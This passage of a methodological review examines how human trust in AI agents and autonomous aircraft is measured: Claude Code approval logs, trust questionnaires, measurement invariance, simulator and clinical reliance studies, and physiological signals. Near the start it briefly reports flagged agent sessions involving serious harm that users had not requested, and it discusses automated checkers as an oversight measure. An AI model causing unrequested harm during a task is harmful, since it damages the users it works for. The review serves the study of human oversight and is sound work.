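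Other explanations also fit the records. People who dislike the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Only some of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample suggest distrust. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to continue alone.

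Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Well-calibrated users would intervene less as an agent improved, but this doesn't show whether staff stopped checking the actions that no longer needed it. The figures are averages for a changing set of tasks, and an AI model judged both the difficulty of each task and whether the agent had succeeded.

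Approval records are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to act but reject 39 per cent of its plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many people approve by habit. That may be true, but careful users would also approve almost every request if almost all of them were harmless.

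An experiment in the same article provides better evidence of inattention. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks, and replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the beginning. The testers may also have been less careful than people whose own files were at risk.

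Anthropic also gave the commands to an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. This directly compares human and machine decisions about the same actions, but it measures accuracy, not trust, because nobody asked users whose judgement they would rather rely on. The 89 per cent also omits false alarms, which mattered so much to the F-16 pilots. A checker that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless, so a fair comparison also needs the share of safe commands that each side refused.

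Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated checker. Users had chosen the method themselves, however, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic sells the agent and was announcing the checker as its new default, so it had an interest in a favourable result.

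All of these records measure reliance, and trust is only one possible reason for it. A programmer may let the agent act freely because she trusts it, because its requests for approval annoy her, because she is working on a copy that she can delete, or because she plans to test the finished code instead of checking each action. Anthropic began making the automated checker the default for many users on 14 August 2026, so later records could show far fewer manual approvals even if nobody's trust had changed.

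## How trust is measured during a mission, and what goes wrong

Asking operators how much they trust an agent takes less guesswork than inferring trust from approval logs, but operators have little attention to spare during a mission. A long questionnaire would interrupt their work, and one given at the end can't show when their trust changed.

### What the main questionnaires ask

Muir's questionnaire, one of the earliest on trust in automation, measures how predictable and dependable people find a machine and how much faith they have in it. Researchers often borrow single items from it. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, for example, people who worked with a robot called Panda answered "to what extent can you count on Panda to do its job?" A single item takes seconds to answer, but if someone misreads it, no other answers can offset the error.

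The scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 is the most common trust questionnaire in research on AI, according to Scharowski's *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some are favourable ("I can rely on this automated system to act consistently") and others unfavourable ("The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome"). Researchers usually reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and then average all 12, which assumes that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one attitude.

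Scharowski tested this assumption with 1,485 people, who observed and rated both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The ratings fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single one. An operator whose aircraft is usually right but makes rare, frightening mistakes might give 6 to all seven favourable statements and all five unfavourable ones. Her average is 4.3 once the unfavourable ratings are reversed. Someone with no opinion, who gives 4 to everything, averages 4. Their scores are almost the same, although the two operators would probably behave quite differently.

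Trust and distrust might appear as separate factors partly because answers to negative statements often cluster together, whatever their subject. Even so, reporting the two separately takes no extra effort and would show whether calling an agent a "machine" makes people more suspicious of it without making them less willing to rely on it.

Two trust questionnaires can also measure different things. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Sato, Braitman and colleagues (2024) compared Jian's scale with one that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to fit Lee and See's theory, and found that the two scales measured different constructs. If one experiment finds that autonomy affects trust and another doesn't, the choice of questionnaire may be the reason.

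Schaefer's 2016 trust scale is for people who work with robots. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used a 12-item version in which people rated qualities such as dependability, reliability and consistency from 0 to 100. Answers to the favourable items overlapped heavily. The published statistics imply that the other items predicted 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in each one. People who rated the aircraft as dependable nearly always rated them as reliable too, so asking about both added little.

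Shorter questionnaires may therefore lose less than expected. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* validates a three-item version of Jian's scale for situations where the full 12 items would take too long.

### Comparing a score for a person with a score for a machine

Suppose an operator gives an analyst 5.0 on a questionnaire and an aircraft 4.75. The difference reflects trust only if the items work the same way for both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, or measurement equivalence. A simple model of how someone answers an item shows what it requires:

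rating = c + k × trust + error

Here c is the item's baseline, and k is how strongly the rating responds to trust. Invariance means that each item has the same c and k whether the operator is rating a person or a machine.

A difference in c can make the ratings differ even when trust doesn't. Suppose the operator trusts the analyst and the aircraft equally, but three of the 12 statements concern qualities like integrity, which she doesn't think a machine can have. If she rates the aircraft one point lower on those three, its average falls by 0.25, which is the whole gap in the example.

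A difference in k is harder to notice because it affects how ratings change. Suppose k is 1 for the aircraft and 0.7 for the analyst, and one mistake lowers her trust in either by two points. Her rating falls by 2 points for the aircraft and 1.4 for the analyst. A researcher would probably conclude that she penalises machines more harshly, as the theory of near-perfect expectations predicts, even though the difference comes only from the questionnaire.

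To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to ratings of both sources, first letting each item's intercept (c) and loading (k) differ between sources and then forcing them to be equal. If the second version fits clearly worse, the items don't work the same way for both sources. Researchers can compare changes in trust only if k is equal, and average trust only if both k and c are equal. The test usually takes hundreds of participants, more than almost any team experiment has, but a large source-label experiment could provide them.

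*Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* says that a scale must be tested for measurement equivalence before it is used to compare groups, and that nobody had yet tested this one. The paper compares ratings of systems across tasks. Even if the items work the same way in every task, they may work differently when the operator rates a human colleague.

*Humans vs. Robots* illustrates how easily participants can misread a trust questionnaire. Participants watched either a human hand or a robot give pointing cues, then completed Jian's scale. In a pilot test, some of those who saw the human hand thought "the system" meant the stage around it. The researchers replaced "system" with "arm", which made clear what participants were rating. But a statement about whether an arm will cause harm may still have an odd meaning when the arm belongs to a person, because the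 person decides what it does.

*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025) proposes a questionnaire with ten core items for rating both people and robots, so a manager could use the same form for a human forklift driver and an autonomous forklift. The items cover only ability and "value congruence", meaning how far the agent's priorities match the rater's. They leave out benevolence because robots can't feel goodwill and many people don't answer questions about it.

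Value congruence covers some objections that a question about accuracy would miss. *Mortal vs. Machine* gives the example of nurses who override a robot that delivers the right drugs, because its route planner puts speed before quiet and it keeps waking children. An operator might think that an aircraft labels vehicles accurately overall but too readily labels doubtful ones hostile. She could have the same objection to a human analyst, and using the same wording for both makes the comparison more plausible. But people can interpret the same words differently for a person and a machine, so the new items need the same test as the old ones.

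### One rating for a whole team

Trust questionnaires often ask about "the system" or "the team", even when it has several members. Kohn and colleagues limit their review of trust measures to single machines and groups that operators see as one unit, but an operator with four agents may not see them as one unit. The table shows three invented operators who would each give their team a 5 if they averaged their trust in its members.

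| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Operator B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Operator C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Operator A should check agent 4 and can mostly leave the others alone. Operator B has mild doubts about all of them. If agents 1 and 2 are people and the other two are machines, operator C strongly prefers people, but her team rating wouldn't show it. A team rating also can't show a pull-down effect, because if agent 4 starts to fail and the rating drops, the operator may have lost a lot of trust in that agent or a little in each.

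Operators who give a single trust rating for a whole team may not average their trust in each agent. An operator might give the team a 2 because one bad agent can ruin the mission, or a 6 because most of the agents are good. Rating each agent separately avoids this problem but takes four times as long, so it makes sense to pair separate ratings with a very short questionnaire.

### Ratings during the mission

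Scielzo and Lin collected trust ratings during the missions. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience used an F-16 simulator to direct four autonomous aircraft against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, lasting up to 15 minutes, they decided which of five radar contacts were real targets and which were decoys. A tablet in the cockpit displayed a confidence score that combined the aircraft's sensor data, and a score above 80 per cent amounted to a recommendation to attack. After each decision, participants saw a message showing whether they had been right.

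Participants could enter their trust on the tablet at any time, from 1 to 5, and the rating panel began to blink after 45 seconds without a rating. Trust clearly varied with the system's accuracy. It averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the recommendations were good or began well, and 2.37 in the two where they were bad or began badly.

These averages give more weight to ratings that participants entered soon after a message about the outcome. That makes the measure more sensitive to good and bad news, so the gap might be smaller in a simple average. Real operators rarely learn so quickly whether they hit a target or a decoy, and without the messages, the ratings might have moved much less.

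Scielzo and Lin checked the new tablet ratings against their adapted version of Schaefer's questionnaire, which participants completed after each mission. The two correlated at 0.59. Some of this correlation must come from the experiment itself, because bad recommendations would lower both scores. Accuracy explained about 46 per cent of the variation in the tablet ratings. If it explained as much of the variation in the questionnaire scores, the two would correlate at about 0.46 even if they had nothing else in common. The correlation is therefore better evidence that both measures distinguish good systems from bad ones than that they rank operators' trust in the same way.

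The correlation is also less precise than it looks. The published figure implies 82 mission records, but only 28 people took part, and Scielzo and Lin seem to have treated the records as independent. Someone who gives high ratings in one mission will tend to give them in the next. If the 82 records were independent, the plausible range for the correlation would be about 0.43 to 0.72. If each person's additional missions added no new information, the range would widen to about 0.28 to 0.79. The true uncertainty is probably between the two, so a positive link is likely but its strength is unclear.

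The tablet ratings didn't correlate significantly with how accurately participants identified targets or how often they followed recommendations. The questionnaire scores correlated significantly with both, at 0.41 and 0.48. Scielzo and Lin write in their discussion that both measures were related to performance, but their results don't support this for the tablet ratings.

A trust measure doesn't have to predict performance to be valid. An operator who trusts an agent follows its recommendations, which helps her performance when they are good and hurts it when they are bad. Across missions with good and bad recommendations, a high correlation between trust and performance may only mean that accurate agents make operators both more trusting and more successful.

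Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions matter, because trust stayed closer to the quality of the first three recommendations than to that of the last two. But they compared average trust over whole missions, which hides the changes that repeated ratings are meant to capture. An operator whose rating falls from 5 to 2 could have the same average as one who gives 3.5 throughout. The first three recommendations also made up most of each mission, so they would dominate the average even if first impressions had no special effect. In addition, a table in the article gives different schedules for missions 3 and 4 than the text does. The table is probably wrong, because it lists only bad recommendations for mission 3, yet participants trusted the system more in that mission.

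Participants rated the four aircraft as a group. They could open each aircraft's sensor data to check the combined score, so they might have traced an error to a single aircraft, but they could not record that on the tablet. They also had no human wingman to rate. Both researchers worked for CAE, the simulator company that funded the study, and they recommend a measure that an earlier CAE study had validated. An independent team should repeat the test.

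Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, paused the task every 45 seconds so that participants could rate their trust on a slider from "not at all" to "completely". This guarantees a rating from everyone at the same moments. The slider ratings agreed well with Jian's longer scale, sharing about 72 per cent of its variation. But a real mission can't pause, and pausing gives participants time to reflect, so they may notice doubts they would otherwise have ignored.

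In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025), participants reported their trust by moving a slider whenever they liked. Each person made between 66 and 281 reports in about an hour. This method interrupts people least, but a long gap between reports may mean either that the operator's trust did not change or that she was too busy to report a change. She is most likely to be too busy during the events that researchers care about.

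### What behaviour reveals besides trust

Researchers can avoid questions altogether and record what operators do. But people have many reasons for accepting or checking a decision:

| Behaviour | As a sign of trust | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a label unchecked | High trust | Heavy workload, habit, low stakes |
| Opens the photograph | Low trust | Spare time, orders to check, curiosity |
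| Overrides the label | Low trust | Knowledge that the aircraft lacks |
| Watches one camera for longer | Low trust | A confusing picture, movement on the screen, tiredness |

Workload tends to make operators appear more trusting than they are, while duty tends to make them appear less trusting. If an operator's orders require her to confirm every label from an aircraft but not those from a qualified analyst, she would appear to distrust machines when judged by a log of her checks. Habit can have either effect. It can make people approve requests without thinking, but a pilot who has always scanned her instruments in a fixed order will keep doing so even when she trusts the autopilot completely.

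An action counted as a sign of distrust can also be part of the task. Rebensky's participants took photographs by hand, and taking fewer would have made them look less distrustful but do the job worse.

Gaze is an attractive measure of trust because cameras can record it continuously without the operator having to do anything extra. According to Scielzo and Lin, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme inferred pilots' trust partly from eye tracking, and Gibbs and colleagues (2024) used gaze and trust ratings to build a preliminary model. But operators also look where their tasks require, and Rindfuss and colleagues warn that workload, fatigue and awareness of the situation all affect gaze and clicks. To use gaze as evidence of trust, researchers would have to compare how long operators watch a reliable and an unreliable aircraft when the two aircraft's cameras show equally interesting scenes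 and the operators have the same amount of other work.

The link between trust and reliance can be weak even when people have no other screens to watch. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists first placed a slider between "definitely benign" (0) and "definitely malign" (100), then saw an AI's answer and could move the slider. The AI was wrong about five images, and the dermatologists knew it was right about 80 per cent of the time.

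One measure of reliance in this experiment was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a dermatologist starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and moves to 50, she has moved 10/40 of the way to the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The average weight was only about 0.1.

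Trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in this measure between dermatologists, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust would therefore learn little about which of them would follow the AI. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that measure whether a person relies on the right advice, not just how much she relies on advice. Küper and colleagues used both. The rates require the person's first answer, the advice and her final answer, and they count only cases in which either her first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

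Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after good advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps despite bad advice. Suppose an operator labels a series of vehicles before she sees the aircraft's labels. In 20 cases she is wrong and the aircraft is right, and she switches to the correct answer in 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60 percent. In another 10 cases she is right and the aircraft is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 7 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 70 percent.

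relative AI reliance = 12/20 = 0.60

relative self-reliance = 7/10 = 0.70

A perfect operator would score 1 on both rates. Someone who always follows the aircraft scores 1 and 0, and someone who never does scores 0 and 1. The rates therefore show whether an operator can tell good advice from bad, rather than being merely compliant or stubborn.

The dermatologists corrected 139 of 1,384 wrong answers after good advice (0.10) and kept 487 of 569 right answers despite bad advice (0.86). Most were much closer to stubborn than compliant. Their accuracy rose from about 64 to 65 per cent, while the AI alone was about 79 per cent accurate.

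The rate of 0.10 may exaggerate the dermatologists' reluctance. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 10 to 50 on a malignant lesion after seeing advice of 80 had gone more than halfway towards the AI's rating, but still counted as not having corrected her answer. In a clinic, a rating of 50 might well lead her to order a biopsy. The dermatologists also judged only images, so they couldn't examine a patient and their mistakes couldn't harm one.

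Dermatologists who trusted the AI more corrected more of their wrong answers but also gave up more of their right ones. More trust made them follow the AI more in general, but did not make them better at recognising its mistakes. The article reports that trust explained 24.1 per cent of the variation in one of these rates and 21 per cent in the other, but the accompanying statistics imply about 5.9 and 4.4 per cent. The larger figures appear to be correlations of 0.24 and 0.21 mistakenly written as percentages.

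Both rates work equally well for a human adviser, despite the name "AI reliance", because the definition of a correct answer doesn't depend on who gave the advice. This makes them useful for comparing people and machines. Suppose the operator scores 0.60 and 0.70 when she believes the labels come from an aircraft. If she scores 0.75 and 0.55 when she believes the same labels come from an analyst, she follows the analyst more readily, whether he is right or wrong. If she instead scores 0.75 and 0.80, she judges the analyst's labels better, perhaps because she reads them more carefully. A single rate of agreement couldn't distinguish these two cases.

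The rates have practical drawbacks. Asking for a first answer takes time and may make the operator more attached to it. Few cases count towards the rates. With 24 labels, two of them wrong, an operator who is right 85 per cent of the time will have only about three chances to correct herself and two to resist bad advice. She would need about six missions to get ten chances to resist bad advice. Even then, resisting 7 out of 10 times is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent, so a short experiment can estimate the rates for a group of operators but hardly for an individual.

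### Brain activity, heart rate and other bodily signals

Bodily signals could in principle track trust without taking up the operator's time. Rindfuss and colleagues tested an unusually wide range of them on 12 people, who reviewed an autonomous system's judgements about whether satellite data showed troop movements. On four days, participants worked with systems that were right either 67 or 84 per cent of the time and communicated either tersely or in natural language. Sensors monitored their heart, breathing, skin and eyes, and measured their brain activity in two ways. The researchers combined these recordings with clicks and background questionnaires to predict the trust ratings that participants gave on a slider every 45 seconds.

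The model explained 64 per cent of the variation in trust ratings from trials it hadn't trained on. Its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.21 for guessing the overall average every time. But those trials came from the same 12 people it had trained on. Rindfuss and colleagues also tested the model on new people and found that its predictions were worse, though they don't report by how much. An operator would therefore need to wear the sensors and rate her trust for several sessions before the model could be useful.

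Even the 64 per cent may come largely from differences between people. Some participants gave high ratings throughout and others gave low ones, so a model can do fairly well by learning to identify each participant. The background questionnaires would help it do that, since two of the 12 people would rarely have the same age and personality scores. Comparing it with a model given only each participant's usual rating would show how much the sensors add. The model was also least accurate for people whose trust swung widely, although those swings are what a live measure most needs to detect.

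One candidate input depended on participants' effort and opinion, because it asked them after each trial how much they had relied on the system. The model used about 320 predictors on average, and an operator would have to wear six kinds of sensor. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in real operations and suggest that one or two might be enough.

Bales and colleagues predicted trust from brain activity alone, recorded through 62 scalp electrodes. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that stacked supplies on a space station and placed either 90 or 30 per cent of them correctly. The researchers modelled each student separately. For most students, models based on how closely brain regions were synchronised predicted trust better than models based on the strength of activity within each region. The improvement ranged from a few per cent to more than 50 per cent.

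Each model was trained and tested on a single student's hour in the laboratory, with the test moments chosen at random. Trust and brain activity both change gradually, so a test moment may closely resemble a training moment a few seconds earlier. Each model also had 30 predictors, which is a lot for a student who reported her trust only 66 times. These results justify further study of synchrony, but they can't show that a headset would work on a new operator, or even on the same one the next day.

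The heart data from the F-16 simulator are weaker still. The simulator's metal shell blocked many of the wireless signals, and Scielzo and Lin had usable readings only from pilots. They found a statistically significant difference between heart rate within 30 seconds of each message about an outcome and heart rate at other times. But the difference was tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations, and the test would have treated successive, related heartbeats as separate observations. The messages included both good and bad news, so a small change in heart rate could mean that pilots paid attention to them, even if their trust didn't change.

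All of these signals also respond to things other than trust. An operator's pulse can quicken because they distrust an aircraft, fear the enemy or have just seen four targets appear at once. When an experimenter makes a system fail, the failure causes distrust, surprise and extra work together, so a model that detects any of the three will seem to detect trust. To separate them, researchers would need to include surprising and demanding events in which the agent performs perfectly.

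A model trained on self-reports also learns their errors, because it is trained to predict the number the participant entered, even if that number is inaccurate. Random errors, such as a slip of the finger, may average out over many ratings, but consistent errors don't. If operators use the slider to rate how well the last decision went, the model will predict that rating instead of their expectations for the next decision. If they give one rating to the whole team, the model can't learn from those ratings which aircraft they distrust.

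Bales and colleagues found that the way participants reported trust ultimately limited the models' accuracy. Some participants moved the slider back and forth before settling on a value, apparently while still making up their minds. The model had to treat every position as a true level of trust, a problem that a better headset wouldn't solve.

The problem is more serious when comparing trust in people with trust in machines. If the questionnaire items work differently for the two, a model trained on the answers will reproduce the distortion in its estimates, where it's harder to notice because the estimates look like physical measurements. Operators also breathe and think differently when they talk with a human analyst than when they read messages on a screen, so a model trained on data from operators working with an aircraft might misclassify the effects of conversation as trust.

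### A minimum design for comparing human and machine sources

None of the experiments with several vehicles compared human and machine agents in the same mission with separate ratings for each. The simplest fair comparison needs four agents, two that the operator believes are people and two that she believes are machines. All four would follow scripts, send messages from the same templates and have the same authority, for example to fill in a label that the operator then confirms. Researchers would swap the descriptions between operators so that each script is attributed equally often to a person and to a machine. They would also describe the two kinds of agent as equally accurate and accountable.

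Each operator would fly three missions, in an order that varies between operators. Each agent makes 12 decisions per mission. In one mission, every agent makes a single mistake. In another, one of the supposed people makes five mistakes, and in the third, one of the supposed machines makes the same five. The operator learns the outcome of every decision. Researchers could then compare how much trust the failing person and the failing machine lose, and whether either failure lowers trust in the other three agents.

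Operators would rate each agent separately before its first decision, then at the same few points in every mission, after both successes and failures. It is enough to ask how likely the agent's next label is to be right and whether the agent should be making this decision at all. The questions are separate because people can accept advice from a source while rejecting its right to decide, as the cadets' choices and comments about their robot adviser suggested. A larger online study could check beforehand that both questions work the same way for people and machines.

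Operators would also give their own label before seeing the agent's. If their first labels are right 80 per cent of the time, each operator will have about 12 chances to correct a wrong label after good advice, and eight to keep a right label after bad advice, from each kind of source. At 30 seconds per decision, the three missions take 72 minutes, plus time for the ratings. Researchers should record workload in every mission and ask at the end whether operators believed the descriptions. Measuring gaze and heart rate is optional.

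The analysis has to treat each operator, rather than each decision or mission, as the independent unit. Researchers would need about 34 operators to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between human and machine sources, and about 90 to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Comparing how trust spreads to the other agents may take more operators, because that effect is probably smaller. To conclude that operators treat people and machines alike, researchers would also need to plan an equivalence test.
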